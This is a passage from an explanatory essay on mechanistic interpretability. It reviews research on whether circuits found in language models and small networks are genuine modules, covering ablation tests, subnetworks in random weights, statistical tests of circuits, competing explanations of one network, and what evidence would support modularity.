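Their other measure, the specificity gap, is the drop in accuracy on a task after removing its own circuit, minus the average drop on the same task after removing the other tasks' circuits. Two invented circuits show why both measures are needed:

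| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the intact model | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy without a random set | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy without the task's own circuit | 15% | 15% |
| Average accuracy without another task's circuit | 16% | 78% |
| Necessity | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Specificity gap | 1 point | 63 points |

Circuits A and B matter equally to their tasks, but only B could be a module for its task. The circuits that Li and Subramani found were like A. For most tasks, removing the circuit did clearly more harm than removing a random set. But the specificity gap was only 0.7 points with one method of estimating importance (EAP-IG) and 5.4 points with another (relevance patching). Using average activations instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

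This is strong evidence that a circuit of heads and MLP blocks need not be a module, but weak evidence that the models lack modules. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP block, for a total of 234 components. A circuit with a tenth of these has about 23, and over 90% of the components in the Gemma circuits found with EAP-IG were MLP blocks. Two circuits with 22 MLP blocks each must share at least 18, because the model has only 26. But each shared block contains thousands of neurons, which could still divide into separate groups for different tasks.

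When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual MLP neurons, removing a task's own circuit harmed performance on that task far more than removing any other task's circuit. This agrees with what Han and colleagues found when they silenced each task's top neurons. However, the important neurons differed greatly from one example to the next. On average, the task's circuit covered about 4% of the neurons that were important for a given example, compared with 78% to 89% for circuits of heads and MLP blocks. In a model with 230,000 neurons, about 23,000 would count as important for each example, and about 900 of those would be in the task's circuit. Some of this variation may be noise, because the importance scores are estimates. If the scores are accurate, the task-specific neurons are a small share of what the model uses to answer any one question.

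Some sharing is unsurprising given what the components do. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) notes that previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads, all of which belong to the indirect-object circuit, contribute to many different tasks. It contrasts them with more specialised components, such as neurons that detect French.

### Subnetworks in random weights

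A search can also find a working subnetwork in a network that has not been trained. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) gave image classifiers random weights and never changed them. They assigned each weight a score, ran the network with only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and used gradient descent to adjust the scores. In a large random network, they found a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights that correctly classified 73.3% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. A conventionally trained network with 21.8 million weights had the same accuracy.

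This is possible because a network has so many subnetworks. There are 190 ways to choose two weights out of 20, but 184,756 ways to choose ten. If each subnetwork has a chance *q* of working, and we treat the chances as independent, the probability that at least one of *S* subnetworks works is

$$1 - (1-q)^S$$

With a *q* of one in a million and ten million subnetworks, this is over 99.99%. In smaller experiments, the search did best when it kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, roughly where there are the most subnetworks to choose from.

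In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) obtained a similar result for translation. They used a single layer of random weights and applied a different mask to it for each layer of the model. With word embeddings from a trained model, the masked networks reached 98% and 92% of the scores of ordinary trained transformers on two standard tests.

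Csordás and colleagues restricted their masks to on/off switches to keep the masks from creating new functions. These results show that on/off switches can also create functions if there are enough weights to choose from. The search for a subnetwork that performs a task may therefore create the subnetwork's ability to perform it.

Comparing the subnetwork with the full network usually reveals the problem. A random classifier does little better than guessing, so a subnetwork that is right 73% of the time behaves very differently from it, and removing that subnetwork can't impair an ability the full network never had. The results from random networks are therefore evidence mainly against methods that select a subnetwork for its task performance without checking that it behaves like the full network and that the full network needs it.

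In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a related problem with learned features. They used sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct a layer's own activations instead of an MLP's output. They trained these on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For each feature, another language model described what activates it, then used that description to judge whether highlighted words in new passages activated it.

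In the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained model. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word's representation with fresh noise every time it occurred, as a control, the descriptions did little better than chance. So the test can detect a complete lack of structure, but it can't reliably distinguish learned structure from structure already present in the text. A random layer that treats every occurrence of "Paris" alike can yield a feature that responds to "Paris" without any training to recognise cities.

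However, features in the random copies tended to respond to just one or a few words at every depth, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from training, but they recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks. A set of features with clear labels, such as "chemistry" and "French", is not by itself evidence that the network has learned separate parts for those subjects.

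### Published circuits under statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, examined the claim that language models carry out their abilities through small subnetworks. They defined three demanding tests for a circuit:

- **Equivalence:** On a randomly chosen input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other. The tests allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
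- **Independence:** After someone removes the circuit, how well the rest of the model does on an input should be statistically unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
- **Minimality:** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one that the experimenters had added at random.

They applied these tests to two circuits that programmers had written into transformers and four that researchers had found in trained ones. The induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier, for example by completing a repeated surname, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a program's documentation.

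| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-written circuits | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction (small transformer) | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring (small transformer) | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect object (GPT-2 small) | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-Than (GPT-2 small) | Failed | Failed | Failed |

A circuit that scored 1% below the model on every input would fail the equivalence test because it would never outperform the model, yet most researchers would consider it an excellent approximation. The failures on independence are more serious, because they indicate that the rest of the model still holds information relevant to the task. Both circuits from GPT-2 small also contained unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues could delete about half of the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of the indirect-object circuit with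 little effect on faithfulness.

Passing a test is also limited evidence, because each test starts from the assumption that the circuit is ideal and rejects it only if the data clearly contradict it. A flawed circuit can therefore pass because the test was too weak to detect the flaw. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens for equivalence and independence.

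Easier tests compared the circuits with random ones. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits that contained 30%. Removing any of the four did more harm than removing random connections from outside it. These circuits clearly aren't arbitrary, so researchers have found something real about how the models perform these tasks.

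None of these tests involves a second task. The shared unit *r* in the four-job network would pass all three of the demanding tests for each of the larger number, the smaller number and the gap, even though silencing it removes all three abilities. Passing such tests can show where a network does one job, but not whether it does other jobs there too.

### Many explanations of one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports an experiment in which a careful search of a network did not single out one circuit. One might expect it to do so if the network had one clearly separate part for the job. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

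They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every test input. When they interpreted each unit in a circuit as a simple logical operation, they found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Many of the circuits may differ only in unnecessary extra parts, but the researchers conclude that preferring the simplest explanation would not narrow the options to one.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for its intermediate steps. XOR has at least two natural algorithms. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, and requires both conditions. The other checks for "*A* without *B*" and "*B* without *A*", and requires either:

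| *A* | *B* | At least one | Not both | *A* without *B* | *B* without *A* | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An algorithm fit only if changing the activations assigned to a step changed the network's output exactly as changing that step would change the algorithm's. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match their steps to parts of the network. So even a successful intervention on a supposed "*A* without *B*" detector doesn't show that the network has that detector and lacks an "at least one" detector.

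The number of explanations grew quickly with the network's size. The median number of interpreted circuits was 38 with two units in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five. Training the network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, although the trend was no longer statistically significant beyond four operations. Language models learn many tasks, so there is some reason to hope that they are less ambiguous than a network that learns only one. But the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

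Exhaustive searches are impossible in language models, but different methods still find different circuits in them. In Li and Subramani's experiments, circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an intersection over union of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks. Which heads and MLP blocks were in a circuit thus depended more on the method than on the task.

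### Ablation choices and backup parts

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* traces the instability of faithfulness scores to six choices about ablation: the size of the units; whether to ablate nodes, connections or whole paths; what value to substitute; which token positions to ablate; whether to destroy or restore information; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the network. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination.

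The choice of replacement value is especially relevant to modularity. Replacing an activation with its average, or with its value on a corrupted prompt, removes only what varies between the prompts. Suppose that on every test prompt, one component adds 5 to the scores of all names because the grammar requires a name next, while another adds 3 to the score of the correct name. Replacing the first component's activation with its average changes nothing, so the search leaves that component out of the circuit. Replacing the activation with zero makes names much less likely, so the model may no longer answer with a name at all.

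The circuit from the first procedure is a reasonable account of how the model chooses between names. But it looks more self-contained than it is, because it works only while the grammar component makes its usual contribution. The circuit omits that component because the researchers held its contribution constant, and any other circuit found this way that relies on the component will omit it too. Two circuits can therefore appear not to overlap even though they share a component.

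Shi and colleagues found that replacing the indirect-object circuit's activations with ones from corrupted prompts did more harm than replacing the entire model's activations in the same way. This anomaly disappeared when they used zeros instead. They conclude that the effect of removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

Backup components can also make a part look less necessary or more specialised than it is. When Wang and colleagues removed the main Name Mover heads from GPT-2 small, those heads seemed almost unnecessary because other heads took over. Suppose a component normally serves both translation and spelling, but only spelling has a backup. Removing the component might lower accuracy by 60 points on translation and 2 points on spelling. It would look like a module for translation, even though the intact network also uses it to spell.

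Whether this matters depends on the purpose. The component is good enough for an engineer who wants to delete translation and keep spelling, but not for a researcher who wants to know how the model spells. To find the component's normal role, the researcher would have to remove the backup as well, or hold the other heads at their original values, as Wang and colleagues did when they traced the effects of single heads.

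### Certified limits on stand-in networks

Circuits made of learned features have another weakness, because researchers find them in a substitute for part of the model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested such substitutes in five families of language models by searching for cases where the substitutes fail and by proving limits on their errors.

The researchers first checked whether the most active features stay the same when a sentence is reworded. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, replacing one word with a synonym could leave an average of only about 11 of the top 20 features unchanged, and rephrasing the sentence could leave about five. GPT-2's transcoders were more stable, keeping about 18 after a synonym replacement and 14 after a rephrasing. The researchers searched for rewordings that would change the top features, so these are not typical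 cases, but worse ones may exist.

Their formal results concern the largest error that a substitute can make. For a transcoder TC that replaces an MLP, they look for the smallest number δ such that

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h)\rVert_\infty \le \delta$$

for every activation *h* in a region around those of the original sentence and its rewordings. The double bars mean the largest difference in any single coordinate. A search for bad cases gives a lower limit on δ, because any error it finds is possible. A verification program gives an upper limit by proving that no activation in the region produces a larger error. For a sparse autoencoder, the method compares the layer's activations with their reconstruction in the same way.

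In GPT-2, both limits rose in the later layers, so the increase in error there is not just an overestimate by the proof. Ladner and Althoff then retrained one of GPT-2's sparse autoencoders to reduce the largest possible error. The proven upper limit fell by about 90%, and fewer features were active at a time. However, they could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive every variation in the region. They attribute much of this instability to GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases. Each proof also covers only one layer, and the regions are still too small for the proofs to be combined into a guarantee for the whole model.

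These results concern the substitutes' accuracy, and Ladner and Althoff didn't test for modules. A large error is a reason to doubt that parts found in a substitute correspond to parts of the model, but a small error wouldn't prove that they do. A transcoder with a δ of zero would give the same outputs as the MLP throughout the region. Inferring the MLP's parts from the transcoder's would still mean inferring structure from outputs, as the inference from task success does, but for a single layer.

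### Whether there must be one true decomposition

Some of these findings seem less troubling if a network can have several good decompositions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* criticises interpretability researchers for assuming that there is a "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the only correct level for finding mechanisms. Similarly, it needn't be a problem that a feature for commas splits into several narrower ones when researchers allow more features. The paper recommends judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

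This seems right about nested parts. A car can be divided into an engine and a gearbox or into individual components, and both divisions are correct. It is less convincing about the rival explanations of XOR that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found while holding both the purpose and the level of detail fixed. Those explanations disagree about which intermediate results the same small network computes.

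Accepting several decompositions also means that if a circuit is good because it suits a researcher's purpose, its usefulness isn't evidence that the network is divided along those lines and no others. But modularity isn't a matter of convenience. Once someone has specified a part, a way of removing it and a list of other jobs, an experiment can determine whether the network can still do those jobs without that part.

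A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation needs only to let people predict and control the network's behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses this reply in describing a dispute about a method that finds subspaces by training. Critics argued that the method's interventions could activate normally dormant pathways, and so misrepresent how the model works. Its defenders answered, in part, that its explanations still allow people to predict and manipulate the model.

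If the goal is prediction, this reply doesn't support any claim about modules, since a formula could predict a network's answers perfectly without corresponding to any of its parts. If the goal is control, making a model worse at one task is easy, but changing one behaviour without affecting the others requires something close to a module. The circuits of heads and MLP blocks in Li and Subramani's experiments would be poor tools for this, because removing the circuit for one task damages performance on the others. A pragmatist who wants precise control must therefore show that a circuit is specific to its task, but not that it is the only correct one.

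### Evidence that would support modularity

The most direct evidence that a circuit is a module would be that removing it impairs the original task but spares others. An experimenter would test many other tasks, including some that resemble the original in their inputs, outputs or difficulty. Sparing a completely unrelated task is a fairly low standard, because Saha and colleagues could separate two recurrent-network tasks that had no computation in common but not tasks that shared most of theirs. Removing the circuits for the other tasks should also spare the original one.

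Another sign of a module would be that the circuit keeps doing its job when activity elsewhere in the network changes, not just when everything else is fixed at an average chosen to suit the task. The string-reversal circuit that Mondorf and colleagues found would fail this test, since it almost stopped working when they combined it with another circuit. Experimenters could replace the activity outside a circuit with activity from unrelated tasks. They could also search for the most damaging values, as Bushnaq and colleagues do with the pieces that their method marks as unimportant.

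Both kinds of evidence should hold on new inputs. Li and Subramani measured damage on examples they hadn't used to find the circuits, to guard against circuits that fit only the original examples. A stricter test would change the form of the task. A circuit for addition found with prompts like "86 + 15 =" should also matter when the same sum is written in words or posed as a word problem. If it doesn't matter in those cases, it may be a circuit for one format, and the network may have learned addition several times, as some of Csordás and colleagues' networks did.

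Finally, the experimenter needs to know how often the procedure finds a "module" where there is none. Removing random parts of the same size and type shows how much damage to expect from any removal, and running the search on networks with random weights shows what it can find without any learned structure. Neither is a complete control, because a trained network can be highly organised without being modular. Shi and colleagues used hand-written circuits to check that their tests would pass a circuit known to be correct. Researchers could also build networks whose jobs share parts, like the one with the unit *r*, and check that their method does not report a separate module for each job.
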